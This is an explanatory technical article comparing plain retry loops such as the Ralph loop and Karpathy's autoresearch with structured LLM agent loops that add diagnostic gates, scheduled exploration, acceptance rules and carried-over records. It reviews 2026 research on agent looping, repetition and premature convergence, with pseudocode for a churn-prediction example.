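# Diagnostic gates and scheduled exploration in LLM agent loops, compared with plain retry loops

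## How a plain retry loop works and what a structured loop adds

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind ChatGPT and Claude, works on a task by taking actions. It opens files, runs code, reads the output and decides what to do next. A single attempt often falls short, so developers put the agent in a loop that returns it to the same task until a result looks good enough. A plain retry loop does little more than this. In a structured loop, the surrounding software also makes the agent inspect the data or its earlier results before each change (a diagnostic gate), sets times when it must try a substantially different approach (scheduled exploration), ends the work by a rule fixed beforehand, and controls what passes from one round to the next. "Diagnostic gate" and "scheduled exploration" are descriptive labels, and researchers use several other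 names for the same methods.

These rules respond to two complaints about plain loops. Agents sometimes repeat an action or idea that has already failed, with no new information to justify another try (blind repetition). They also tend to settle early on one approach while better ones remain untried (premature convergence). But a forced inspection uses model calls that could have gone to another attempt, and a forced change of direction can interrupt work that was going well. Only experiments can show whether the rules help more than they hurt, and most of the relevant ones date from 2026.

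### The parts of an agent

Both kinds of loop are built from model calls, in which a program sends text to the model and the model returns text. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the text of each call must include everything the model should take into account. This text is the chat context, and it contains the instructions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier actions. It has a maximum length, which developers count in tokens (words or fragments of words).

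A tool is an operation that the program offers to the model, such as "run this command" or "edit this file". The model responds with a request to use the tool, ordinary software carries out the request, and the output goes into the context for the next call. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in its developer documentation that the model evaluates the prompt, calls tools, receives the results and repeats this cycle until the task is complete.

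The harness is the software around the model that does all this. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* defines it as the scaffold that manages context, tool use, prompts, state and control flow. In Anthropic's glossary, the coding product Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it. The harness works on a workspace, meaning the files, code and logs on disk. The workspace stays the same when the chat context is cleared, and loops differ a good deal in how they use this persistence.

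The last part is the verifier, which judges the result. It can be a test suite, a metric on data the agent did not train on, or another model. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) ranks verifiers in five levels: deterministic checks such as a program's exit code, written rules, delayed evidence from real use, a model acting as judge, and a human who approves the work. Macedo classified fifty published loops by hand and found that 70 per cent relied mainly on the top two levels and 22 per cent on a model judge.

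Macedo also distinguishes between two loops that share a name. The inner loop is the cycle of tool calls, which every harness already contains. The outer loop starts the agent, checks its output, and either restarts it or stops. Retry loops and structured loops are both outer loops. One pass of the outer loop (propose a change, carry it out, evaluate it) is a round.

### The Ralph loop

The best-known plain retry loop takes its name from Ralph Wiggum, the dim and cheerful boy in *The Simpsons*. Geoffrey Huntley, in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, gives the whole method as one line for a Unix shell:

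`while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done`

`while :` starts an endless loop. `cat PROMPT.md` reads a text file of instructions, and the vertical bar passes that text to the coding agent. When the agent exits, the shell starts a new one with the same file. HumanLayer's *A Brief History of Ralph* dates the post to July 2025 and gives an earlier form of the command, which ran Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph.

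Huntley used the loop to build a new programming language, CURSED. One round went roughly as follows:

1. A new agent starts with an empty chat context and reads the prompt.
2. The prompt sends it to the specification files and to `fix_plan.md`, a to-do list in order of priority.
3. The agent picks the most important item. Before it writes anything it searches the existing code, because agents often conclude wrongly that a feature is missing and build it a second time.
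4. It makes the change and runs the tests for that part of the program.
5. If the tests pass, it updates the to-do list and records the new version in git, a system that stores every saved state of a project.
6. It exits, and the shell starts the next round.

The loop stores all progress in the workspace. Huntley wants a fresh chat context for each round because he finds that results get worse as the context fills, and he estimates that about 170,000 tokens are usable. For the same reason, he limits the agent to one item per round, at least until the project is running well. He calls the tests "back pressure", along with type checkers, static analysers and security scanners, because each can reject bad code without his help.

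Huntley made many of the corrections to this loop himself, from outside it. He watched the agent's output for patterns of bad behaviour and rewrote the prompt when he saw one. He threw away the to-do list many times, and some mornings he found code that no longer compiled and had to choose between repairing it and resetting to an earlier version. About a month into the project, he noticed that his own specification defined one keyword twice, for two conflicting purposes, which had already wasted a lot of time. The prompt printed in his post includes an instruction for the agent to update the specifications if it finds inconsistencies in them.

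Anthropic later turned the technique into a plugin for Claude Code and added stopping conditions that the one-line version lacks. According to Anthropic's *Ralph Loop*, the user gives a prompt, a completion phrase such as "DONE" and a maximum number of iterations. When the agent tries to end its session, a stop hook (a script that the harness runs at that moment) blocks the exit and feeds in the same prompt again. File changes and git history persist between iterations. The loop ends when the agent outputs the phrase or reaches the maximum.

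This design has two weaknesses. The phrase is the agent's own statement that it has finished, so it is only as reliable as the checks the agent chose to run. The chat context also keeps growing as the session continues, until the harness has to summarise or discard parts of it. Sawers (2026), in *Unpacking the ‘unpossible’ AI coding logic of Ralph Wiggum*, reports Huntley's objection that after a few such summaries the agent may be working from a distorted version of its original instructions. Sawers also describes a tighter setup that Chris Tate, a developer at the software company Vercel, used to move a project from one testing tool to another. Tate replaced the agent's statement with conditions that a program can check (the tests pass, the new configuration file exists, the old one is gone, no code refers to the old tool) and capped iterations, tokens and cost.

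Newer harnesses have retrying built in. In Claude Code, the user types `/goal` and a condition, and after each turn a second, smaller model checks whether the condition holds. According to Anthropic's documentation, this model reads only the conversation. It doesn't run commands or open files, so a test result counts only if the working agent has shown it in the conversation. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a command of the same name. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* also lists other kinds of loop, such as ones that run on a timer, but the goal-based kind descends directly from Ralph.

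Retrying with feedback predates all of these products. In 2023, the Self-Refine method had a model draft an answer, criticise it and revise it. Reflexion, from the same year, had an agent write a short lesson after each failed episode to use in its next attempt.

### Karpathy's autoresearch loop

Ralph suits tasks that can be finished. Many data science and machine learning tasks instead have a score that could always be a little better. For those, the standard plain loop is *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), which gave an agent a small but real program for training a language model and let it experiment overnight.

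The setup has three main files. `prepare.py` holds the data preparation and scoring code, which the agent may not change. `train.py` holds the model and its training procedure, all of which the agent may change. `program.md` holds the human's instructions. In each round the agent edits `train.py`, trains for exactly five minutes and reads the score, which measures how well the model predicts unseen text. The agent keeps the edit if the score has improved and otherwise restores the previous version. The fixed training time makes any two edits comparable and allows about twelve experiments an hour.

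A plain loop with a good metric is a strong baseline for any structured design. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reports that one two-day run made 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which together sped up the training of a larger model by 11 per cent. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) applied the pattern to a very different problem, matching recordings of Quran recitation with the text, starting from an empty stub. The loop's best program was about ten times better on held-out data than a pipeline that engineers had refined for months, and the paper reports that it has since replaced that pipeline in the live application.

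The loop keeps an edit only if it immediately beats the current best, so it discards a new approach that starts out worse, even if ten rounds of refinement would make it better than the old one. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026), which adapts Karpathy's loop to economic forecasting, calls this rule greedy and notes that evolutionary or tree search could replace it.

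### The two loops side by side

Suppose a telephone company wants to predict churn, that is, which customers will cancel. It has a working model in `train.py` and scores it by AUC on a set of validation customers. AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen customer who left a higher risk than a randomly chosen customer who stayed, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A plain retry loop for this task, with Karpathy's keep-or-restore rule and Ralph's completion phrase, looks like this:

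```
save train.py;  best = score(train.py)

for round = 1 to 50:
    run_agent("Improve the churn model in train.py.
               Write DONE when finished.")
    new = score(train.py)
    if new > best:   save train.py;  best = new
    else:            restore the saved train.py
    if the agent wrote DONE:   stop

return the saved train.py
```

A structured loop for the same task adds something at four places, marked A to D:

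```
save train.py;  best = score(train.py);  record = empty

for round = 1 to 50:
    findings = run_agent("Report where the saved model fails
                          and why. Edit nothing.", record)      # A
    if findings are missing:   go to the next round             # A

    if round is 10, 20, 30 or 40:
        aim = "Try a different kind of model."                  # B
    else:
        aim = "Refine the saved model."

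    run_agent("Improve the churn model.", findings, aim, record)
    new = score(train.py)
    if new > best + margin and leak_check(train.py) passes:     # C
        save train.py;  best = new
    else:
        restore the saved train.py

    add the change, its score and the verdict to record         # D
    if nothing was saved in the last 15 rounds:   stop          # C

return the saved train.py
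```

**Before the round (A).** In the plain loop, the agent may look at the data or go straight to editing. In the structured loop, it cannot edit until a report exists. Suppose the customer table has a column for retention calls, which staff fill in only after someone has asked to cancel. A model that uses this column will score very well on past customers but fail on future ones, for whom the column is still empty. An agent that has to explain where the model's accuracy comes from might notice the problem. Under Shin's instructions, the agent reads the end of the run log for a diagnosis only after a crash, so a misleadingly high score would not prompt one.

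**The loops differ in how they choose what to try (B).** The plain loop leaves the choice to the agent, which might spend forty rounds adjusting the settings of the model it began with. The structured loop divides the budget between refining the best version so far (exploitation) and trying something substantially different (exploration). The pseudocode uses a fixed schedule, which explores at preset rounds regardless of recent progress. The alternative is a stall trigger, which starts exploration once the score has stopped improving. The pseudocode is too simple to use as it stands, because it gives a new kind of model only one round to beat a well-tuned old one. A workable schedule would give it several.

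**At the end (C).** The structured loop adds an acceptance gate at the end of each round and a stopping rule for the whole run. To pass the gate here, a result must improve by more than chance variation and pass a check for leaked information. The stopping rule ends the run when a stated condition is met, not when the agent announces that it is finished. Users of ordinary harnesses already write such rules by hand. *Practical Loop Engineering* (Osmani, 2026) gives an example goal for speeding up a web page, under which the run aborts after two turns without improvement and stops after ten turns in any case.

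The loops also differ in **what they carry over (D)**. When the plain loop restores the saved file, it erases the failed edit, and an agent with a fresh context can propose the same edit again in the next round. The structured loop's record prevents this if the agent reads it. Real plain loops often carry over more than the pseudocode does. Ralph has its to-do list, and Shin's agents began every round by reading a table of all earlier experiments, each with its score and the label "keep", "discard" or "crash". The difference between plain and structured loops is therefore one of degree, and for an experiment to be useful, researchers have to state which of the four places they changed.

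*ATTUNE*, a system that speeds up the training of language models on large clusters, adds something at all four points. According to *ATTUNE* (2026), the agent states a hypothesis, launches one change, and profiles the run when the bottleneck is unclear. It ranks candidates by expected gain and confidence, using its diagnosis, a catalogue of known adjustments, the source code and a ledger of past runs. Fixed checks outside the agent determine which measurements count and whether a candidate may ship, and lessons from one campaign carry over to later ones.

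*A-Train* (2026), which describes a system for a closely related task, takes the opposite approach. It cites earlier evidence that human heuristics built into a loop can narrow what an agent tries and so limit the speed-up it reaches. Its developers found that stronger agents could coordinate investigation, editing and testing on their own, and they cut the loop down to a goal, feedback and the necessary files. If the developers are right, structure that helps a weak model may hold back a strong one. Even so, *A-Train* keeps a memory of verdicts, because losing one could have led the agent to retry a version that had already failed. The record looks like the least disputed of the four places.

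### What a fair comparison needs

A structured loop nearly always does better than a single run, in which the agent attempts the task once. This is weak evidence that the structure helps, because the loop also gets many more tries. Two simple baselines show how much the extra tries help. In restarts from scratch, the agent starts over with a clean workspace and an empty context until an attempt passes or the budget runs out. In best-of-N, the agent completes a fixed number N of independent attempts, and the verifier picks the highest-scoring one.

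Repetition alone can improve results a lot. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, at least one of N succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^N. For *p* = 0.2 and N = 10, this is about 0.89. A structured loop that used ten times the budget of a single run and succeeded 80 per cent of the time would succeed four times as often as the single run, but less often than ten independent restarts. The formula can overstate the benefit of restarts, however, because attempts may not be independent. If an agent always solves the same fifth of the tasks and never solves the others, ten restarts still give 20 per cent. Experimenters therefore have to run this baseline rather than calculate it.

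Shin's forecasting study shows how much results can vary between runs with the same setup. Three agents began with the same script, model and instructions, and each had a budget of about 200 experiments. The task was to combine professional forecasts of euro-area growth with as little error as possible. Relative to a simple average of the forecasts, the first run cut the error by 14 per cent, the second by 49 and the third by 19. Without a single correction for recent bias, the second run's gain shrinks to 13 per cent. A hypothetical structured loop that used 600 experiments and cut the error by 40 per cent would do much better than the first run, but worse than the best of the three, which together used about as many experiments.

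Restarts are hard to beat because they discard mistakes along with progress. Each new attempt can take a different approach, whereas each round of a loop inherits the files and errors of the previous round. A structured loop can beat restarts only if the information it carries forward is worth more than a fresh start. A fair test gives each method the same number of calls, steps or tokens. Matching the number of rounds is not enough, because the structured churn loop above runs the agent twice per round. It should be compared with a plain loop of about 100 rounds, or with restarts that use as many tokens in total.

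Picking the best of many results is also risky, because some of the winner's lead is luck. In Shin's study, the third run beat the first on the data used for the search. On later data, which Shin assembled after the search ended, the first run was still 5 per cent better than the simple average, while the third was 9 per cent worse. The later period covers only 36 quarters, too few to rank the methods firmly, but the reversal is reason enough to score each method's final choice once on data not used to select it.

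Both loops also have to run the same model. *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers* (2026) points out that purpose-built research harnesses make it hard to separate the harness's contribution from the ability of the agent inside it. The cleanest comparison keeps the model, task and budget fixed and switches the added parts on or off one at a time, with the plain retry loop as one arm.

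## Repeated actions and early settling: how they are measured

Blind repetition is a fault in single actions, such as when an agent in the churn task submits the same failed edit three times. Premature convergence is a fault in a whole run. An agent on the same task that tries new settings for the same kind of model in every round never repeats an action, but it may still have settled too early.

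Researchers can count repeated actions from an action log alone. To count cases of early settling, they also have to decide when two attempts belong to the same approach and know whether a better approach existed, since settling early on the best option is not a fault. Most experiments on early settling therefore use artificial tasks in which the researchers set the best answer themselves.

### Counting repeated actions

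*TIDE* (2026), a framework for diagnosing agents from records of their actions, treats a run as a path through the possible states of the task. A cycle is a stretch of the path that starts and ends in the same state and has no shorter cycle inside it. An action that changes nothing is a cycle of length one. A loop is a cycle that exactly repeats the cycle immediately before it. The measure is then:

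`Loop Ratio = actions inside loops / all actions`

The first pass through a cycle does not count, because going somewhere and coming back may be how the agent learns that nothing is there. Suppose an agent makes ten moves through rooms A to E:

```
 1  right   A -> B
 2  left    B -> A    a cycle of two actions
 3  right   A -> B
 4  left    B -> A    the same cycle again: 2 loop actions
 5  down    A -> C
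 6  down    C -> C    blocked: a cycle of one action
 7  down    C -> C    the same cycle again: 1 loop action
 8  down    C -> C    the same cycle again: 1 loop action
 9  right   C -> D
10  right   D -> E
```

Four of the ten actions lie in loops, so the Loop Ratio is 0.4. (Actions 2 and 3 also form a cycle, from B back to B, but the agent never repeats it.)

*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) instead counts a step as a repeat if the agent made the same tool call, with the same arguments, earlier in the run and got the same output. If each reply names the room entered or says "blocked", actions 3, 4, 7 and 8 are repeats under this rule too. But the paper's main statistic, the loop rate, is the share of runs with at least one repeat, so a run with a single wasted step counts as much as this one. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, has a built-in detector that reports an agent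 as stuck only when the same action has returned the same output four times in a row, so it would not flag this run. Loop figures from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same rule.

*TIDE* reports the Loop Ratio for seventeen models in five environments. In BlocksWorld the agent stacks blocks in a given order, and in FrozenLake it crosses a grid without falling into holes. The others are Sudoku, AlfWorld (household chores described in text) and WebShop (finding a product in a simulated online shop). These are the values for eight of the models, in per cent:

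| Model | FrozenLake | BlocksWorld | WebShop | Sudoku | AlfWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 63.3 | 51.0 | 17.5 | 15.7 | 10.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5.4 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 14.7 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 32.0 | 15.8 | 36.7 | 22.5 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 9.8 | 28.5 | 4.5 | 34.3 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 37.7 | 1.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 | 0.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.7 | 1.0 | 9.2 | 0.0 | 9.5 |
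| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The strongest models hardly loop in these short games. *TIDE* concludes that larger models within a family loop less. The Qwen3 results mostly agree, but in FrozenLake the 30-billion-parameter model loops slightly more than the 4-billion-parameter one. The "Thinking" version, which reasons at length before each action, loops less in two environments and more in three.

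For four models in FrozenLake, *TIDE* also plots each task's Loop Ratio against a measure of how early and how reliably the agent solves it, and finds that more looping goes with less progress. However, the ratio is a poor way to compare models, because an agent can avoid loops and still fail. In FrozenLake, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct loops seven times as much as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but succeeds on 61 per cent of tasks, compared with 12 per cent for the Llama model.

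Stronger models loop on longer tasks. Chen and colleagues tested Qwen3 and Gemini models on CodeGym, which turns coding problems into sequences of tool calls. The harness summarised the history whenever it grew too long. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48 per cent of runs with a loop and 12 per cent of runs without one. Some of this gap may come from hard tasks, which could cause both looping and failure.

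Free runs are also hard to compare because two agents soon reach different situations. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by freezing an agent's context just before a decision and prompting every model for only the next action. In one group of test cases, the history already contains repeated actions, and the agent should notice this and try something else. A second model then judges whether the chosen action is faithful to that history.

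### Why agents repeat themselves

Many failed actions change nothing, so the agent sees the same thing as before, such as a shut door or the same row from a search. The second attempt differs from the first only in that the chat context now contains a record of the first.

Chen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B for its next action at 300 points in CodeGym runs, with and without the record of its latest completed call. The model repeated that call 3.3 per cent of the time with the record and 48.8 per cent of the time without it. Summaries lose such records, which helps to explain why 57.3 per cent of Qwen3-8B's runs contained a loop with summaries, compared with 29.0 per cent with the full history.

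However, keeping a record of the agent's past actions is not enough to prevent loops. With summaries that listed these actions, the loop rate was still between 52.0 and 62.7 per cent. In a quarter of the runs with standard summaries, the agent repeated a call that still appeared word for word in its context.

In very small models, a record of a failed tool call in the context can make the same call more likely. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) chose a tool call that was bound to fail and compared the model's probability of writing it before the attempt with its probability after the harness had added the call and its error message to the context.

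`corrective gain = log P(failed call | context before) − log P(failed call | context after)`

A positive gain means the record makes a repeat less likely. The gain was negative in all six models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters). Among four candidate calls, the average probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral reply that gave no hint of success or failure. Most of the effect remained. About 83 per cent of it came from the presence of the failed call's text, because language models tend to copy strings already in their context. Some of the error messages did affect the models' output. In program repair, Python's error output made the models slightly less likely to repeat the faulty code, but the tendency to copy it was many times stronger.

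Gumaan also let a model with half a billion parameters work freely on 24 simulated office tasks, with different ways of handling a failed call:

| What the harness does after a failed call | Failed calls that exactly repeat an earlier failure | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the call and the error in the context | 31% | 42% |
| Does the same, with an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 58% |
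| Replaces the call with a short description of what went wrong | 16% | 33% |
| Deletes the attempt | 80% | 33% |
| Blocks the failed text while the model is writing | 8% | 42% |

With so few tasks, the table supports only the large differences in repetition. Deletion made repetition much more common, and blocking made it much rarer. The instruction's effect on repetition could be chance, but it raised success, for reasons Gumaan could not identify. The measures that cut repetition did not raise success.

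Deletion did poorly, even though a failed call's text encourages repeats, because in the free runs the model had chosen the failed call itself. Deletion restores the context that led to that choice, and a model that always takes the most probable next word will then choose the same call again. In the first experiment, Gumaan supplied the failing calls, so the model had no leaning towards them beforehand. Gumaan concludes that the context after a failure has to differ from the context before it, and that the difference must not be the failed action itself.

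The plain churn loop breaks this rule whenever it restores the saved file and starts a fresh agent with the same prompt. Most agents sample their output with some randomness, so an exact repeat is less likely.

An experiment with a mechanical puzzle fits the same explanation. In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, open a simulated box whose parts block one another, and they falsified some of the reports on whether a part had moved. The model solved 23 per cent of trials when the reports were accurate, and 2.85 times as many when 40 per cent of them were false. With the false reports it also fell into fewer loops, which they define as any sequence of three or more actions that recurs within a trial. A false report at least changes the context the model acts on. The link between fewer loops and more successes is a correlation, though, and some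 of the gain may have another cause.

Copying probably matters less in larger models. Gumaan tested three sizes of one model family, SmolLM2, and found a weaker effect in the larger models. Chen and colleagues found that the record helped Qwen3-8B overall and that its wording made little difference. At points where the model had looped, it repeated the call in 15.3 per cent of samples with the original record, 17.6 per cent with a one-line statement of it and 43.3 per cent with no record.

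Repetition also matters for the restart formula in the previous section, which assumes that attempts are independent. Gumaan cites a model by Yang (2026), fitted to results on real software bugs, in which a retry fails more often if the failed attempt is still in its context. Treating such retries as independent overstates by 17.4 percentage points the chance that at least one of three succeeds.

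### Blocking repeats, resampling and retraining

The simplest remedy is a program that blocks exact repeats of earlier calls. Chen and colleagues tested one on Qwen3-8B that returned the earlier result instead of rerunning the call. In 71.3 per cent of tasks the agent still proposed a call it had already made, compared with 69.8 per cent without the blocker, and its success rate and number of steps changed little. Other interventions used a detector that fires when the agent seems stuck. The loop rate was 57.3 per cent with no intervention, 58.7 per cent with a reminder and 55.3 per cent with a Reflexion-style self-critique. Ending the run when the detector fired lowered success from 25.1 to 21.7 per cent, so some of those agents would have recovered on their own.

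Lee and Choi (2026), in *CANDID*, had similar trouble with written feedback. Their agents operate a desktop computer from screenshots, using models small enough to run locally. When a detector found repetition and the agent wrote a reflection on it, the agent still repeated exactly the same action in 61.5 per cent of cases. Their own method makes the software choose among alternatives:

1. A rule compares the proposed action with a window of recent ones and flags it if similar actions have occurred often enough. Two clicks count as similar if they land close together.
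2. For flagged actions only, the model judges whether the run is really stuck.
3. If it is, the model generates four candidate actions from the same screen, with more randomness than usual.
4. The software discards candidates that are malformed, match the loop or declare the task finished, and it merges duplicates. The model picks from the rest. If none remain, the original action goes ahead.

This depends on the model being able to generate alternatives, which it often can. When an agent was repeating itself, all four candidates differed in 47.7 per cent of cases and were identical in only 8.4 per cent.

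Most of Lee and Choi's results combine loop recovery with a second check on when a task is finished. Only Qwen3-VL-8B used loop recovery alone. Its success rate on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, rose from 32.8 to 34.8 per cent with a 50-step limit and from 33.4 to 35.4 per cent with a 100-step limit, averaged over five trials. The gain is too large for chance to explain easily, but small for a model that had been repeating its previous action on about a third of its steps.

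Chen and colleagues go further and retrain the model. They search its past runs for loops and pair each looping action with the first later action that broke the loop. Training on these pairs makes the loop-breaking actions more probable and the looping actions less probable. The method needs no correct answers or human labels, since both actions come from the agent's log. With 8,000 pairs, Qwen3-8B's loop rate fell from 57.3 to 6.1 per cent. Training the model only to imitate the loop-breaking actions left the rate at 37.7 per cent, so much of the reduction came from including examples of what to avoid.

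Task success rose only from 25.1 to 25.9 per cent at this size, compared with about 7 points in two larger Qwen3 models. This may be partly because the trained agent stops sooner. It took 4.67 steps per task, compared with 15 for the original, and at points where the original had looped, the share of agents that declared the task finished rose from 3.6 to 24.0 per cent. Looping also fell as a share of steps, from 24.9 to 2.5 per cent, so shorter runs do not fully explain the drop in looping.

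But an agent can also have a low loop rate because it gives up early. With a higher learning rate, the same training produced a loop rate of 0.7 per cent, an average of 1.6 steps per task and a success rate of 19.3 per cent. More randomness in the untrained model's choices raised both its loop rate (to 63.3 per cent) and its success rate (to 29.3 per cent). Tuning a harness to minimise loops may therefore make the agent worse, so any report of a loop rate should include the success rate.

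### When repetition is useful

An agent that runs the test suite after every edit makes the same call each time, and that call should not be blocked. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, 29.9 per cent of the untrained Qwen3-8B's repeated calls returned something new, usually because the agent had changed something in between. A detector that checks only the action would have flagged these calls as loops. Chen and colleagues' rule avoids this error by also requiring the observation to be the same. After training, 69.8 per cent of the remaining repeated calls returned new information.

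Comparing observations does not solve every case. An agent that checks every ten minutes whether a training job has finished will get "still running" many times in a row, and an exact-repeat rule will count each check after the first as a loop. A rule that looks for similar actions will likewise count scrolling through a long page as a loop, which is one reason Lee and Choi have the model check the rule's result. Rules also miss loops, such as when an agent effectively repeats a failing command by changing one irrelevant digit, because neither the action nor its text is the same.

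Repeating an action is also useful when results are noisy. If the churn model's score varies with the random seed, a second run of the same code shows whether a high score was luck. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) studied how agents divide a fixed budget between testing new candidates and re-testing promising ones, using a simulated laboratory where each experiment gives a noisy reading. Three of the five models re-tested too much and used most of their budget on it. Another re-tested too little and, on an artificial data set, relied on single readings. A cap on repeats would have helped the first three models but made this one worse.

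In this study, the models that re-tested too much did so because they ran short of new candidates worth trying. When given a list of untried candidates, they re-tested less, and two of them made much better final choices on real protein data.

### Counting early settling

*Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that separates failures to explore from failures to use what the agent already knows. The agent moves around a grid and learns what a cell contains only by entering it. Some cells hold tasks, which may require completing other tasks first, and the agent wins by completing a goal task. Task names are random codes, so general knowledge doesn't help.

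The software knows the whole map and can tell at each step what a sensible agent might do:

- If no task the agent has found is ready to complete, it has to explore.
- If the goal is ready, or other tasks are ready and no unvisited cells remain, it has to exploit what it knows.
- If some task other than the goal is ready and unvisited cells remain, it may do either.

A move counts as an error if it brings the agent no closer to any useful destination. It counts as an exploration error in the first situation, an exploitation error in the second, and both in the third.

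Distance alone would let some agents off too lightly. An agent midway between two unvisited cells could walk back and forth for ever, always getting closer to one of them. Where there is more than one useful destination, the researchers therefore also compute a stale score from the moves since the agent last made progress:

`S = c + e + n`

Here *c* is the number of separate closed circuits in the path, *e* counts every use of a connection between two cells beyond the second, and *n* counts every visit to a cell beyond the second. A move that raises S is an error. Suppose three cells are in a row. An agent that walks from the left cell to the right cell and back has used each connection twice, so S is 0 and it has made no error. Like the Loop Ratio, S does not penalize one trip down a dead end and back. If the agent sets out again, its first step uses the left-hand connection a third time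 and enters the middle cell a third time, which raises S to 2. Its next step uses the right-hand connection a third time, which raises S to 3, so both steps are errors.

Across thirteen models, the logarithm of the exploration error accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variation in success rates, and that of the exploitation error for 0.6 per cent. The design of the task partly explains this difference, since an agent cannot complete a goal it has never found. Exploitation can matter much more in data science, where refining a known model can bring most of the gain.

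The researchers' changes to the harness are stronger evidence that exploration was the problem. When the prompt told GPT-4.1 to prioritise unvisited cells, it made fewer exploration errors and had its highest success rate among the four prompts. Adding a memory summary, which ordinary software wrote from observations the agent had already received, helped much more. GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 63.0 to 92.6 per cent, and its exploration error fell from 0.297 to 0.053.

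The grid summary also listed the reachable cells the agent had not yet visited, and Karim and Keon's successful list consisted of untried candidates. A list of what remains to be tried may be more useful to an agent than a list of what it has done, which would explain why Chen and colleagues found that lists of past actions barely reduced looping. This is only a plausible explanation, because no experiment here compares the two kinds of list directly, and the models and tasks differ. If it is right, the record in a structured loop should include untried options as well as past failures.

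Grid errors mostly measure aimless movement. Two other experiments come closer to measuring whether an agent settles on one idea. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent delegated work to one of two peers, one better than the other, in each of 50 rounds. The researchers repeated this 30 times and counted how often the agent chose the better peer in each run. UCB, a standard algorithm that favours options it has tried less often, tried both peers and then mostly chose the better one. The language models committed to one peer within the first few rounds and stayed with it. In many runs they chose the better peer in nearly all 50 rounds, and in many others they almost never chose it.

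An average would have hidden this pattern. If half the runs choose the better peer in all 50 rounds and half never do, the mean is 25, the same as for an agent that picks at random between the two. Premature convergence is visible in the spread of outcomes across runs, which is one more reason to run each kind of loop several times.

*Failing to Explore* (2026) includes a task in which the agent looks for the highest point of a hidden curve by querying its height at chosen positions. Models often found a local peak early and spent most of the remaining budget on positions close to it. Every query could be new, so a loop detector would not flag them. Simple programs that explored first and then refined the best result beat the models in every task and at every budget.

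Training may contribute to the habit. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) put agents in environments with no task and measured what share of the important places, objects and states they discovered. Qwen3-4B found 28.5 per cent on average, and 18.8 per cent after further training that rewarded it for completing tasks. A model that has learned to go straight for the goal may need the harness to make it explore first.

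All these measures rely on something a real project lacks, such as a complete map or a known best answer. In the churn task, nobody knows in advance which kinds of model are worth trying, and whether a new set of features is a new approach or a variation on the old one is a matter of judgement. Researchers who study scheduled exploration have to make that judgement themselves, for instance by sorting an agent's ideas into groups, or basins, and counting how many groups the agent visits.

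## Required checks on the data before each round

The diagnostic gate in the structured churn loop is worth its extra model calls only if the required report leads the agent to make better changes than it would have made without it.

### What the gate reads and what it must produce

For a table of customers, the agent first counts the missing values in each column and looks for customers who appear in both the training and validation sets. It also looks for columns that reveal the answer, as the record of retention calls does. Then it breaks the saved model's errors down by group. Suppose the model has an AUC of 0.84 overall but only 0.55 for customers in their first three months. Without the breakdown, the agent may spend ten rounds on small adjustments because it doesn't know which customers to work on. Logs of failed runs are also useful because they contain crash messages and the scores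 of rejected changes.

An agent can print a table of missing values and then ignore it, so a gate also needs a written diagnosis that commits the agent to something. In *Trace-to-Architecture* (2026), an agent that revises a harness must first assign every task that lost points to a group with a shared cause or mark it as unresolved. The agent links its edit to the tasks and steps the edit should affect, and records the conditions for accepting the edit before running the test. *MetaBench-Harness* (2026) asks for the evidence behind each proposed revision, the expected direction of the score, the risks and a plan for undoing the change. In *AskALCF* (2026), which describes a support system for supercomputer users, a human reviewer makes the diagnosis and names in advance which cases should improve and which should stay the same.

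A diagnosis is easier to test when it names both the cases a change should improve and the cases it should leave alone. In the churn task, the agent might write that the model fails on new customers because it relies on yearly spending, and that adding spending since joining should improve predictions for them without changing predictions for everyone else. If the overall score then rises because of long-standing customers, the model has improved but the diagnosis was wrong, and the agent should not base further changes on that diagnosis.

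### How the harness enforces the check

A gate is part of the harness and blocks the editing tool until a condition is met, whereas an agent can skip a prompt instruction such as "always inspect the data first". For example, the coding harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) blocks the agent from editing or overwriting a file it has not read in the current session. The harness also keeps a fingerprint of the file's contents to detect whether something else has changed the file since. Tool errors go back to the agent as ordinary output, so a blocked agent can read the file and try again. This check stayed on in all the paper's comparisons, so they do not measure its effect.

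A gate for the churn loop could work like this:

```
allow_edit = false

for attempt = 1 to 3:
    report = run_agent("Inspect the data and the saved model.
                        Fill in every field of the report.",
                       tools = read-only)
    problems = fields left empty
             + figures that differ from the harness's own figures
    if there are no problems:
        allow_edit = true;  stop trying
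    else:
        send the list of problems back to the agent

if allow_edit is false:   skip this round
```

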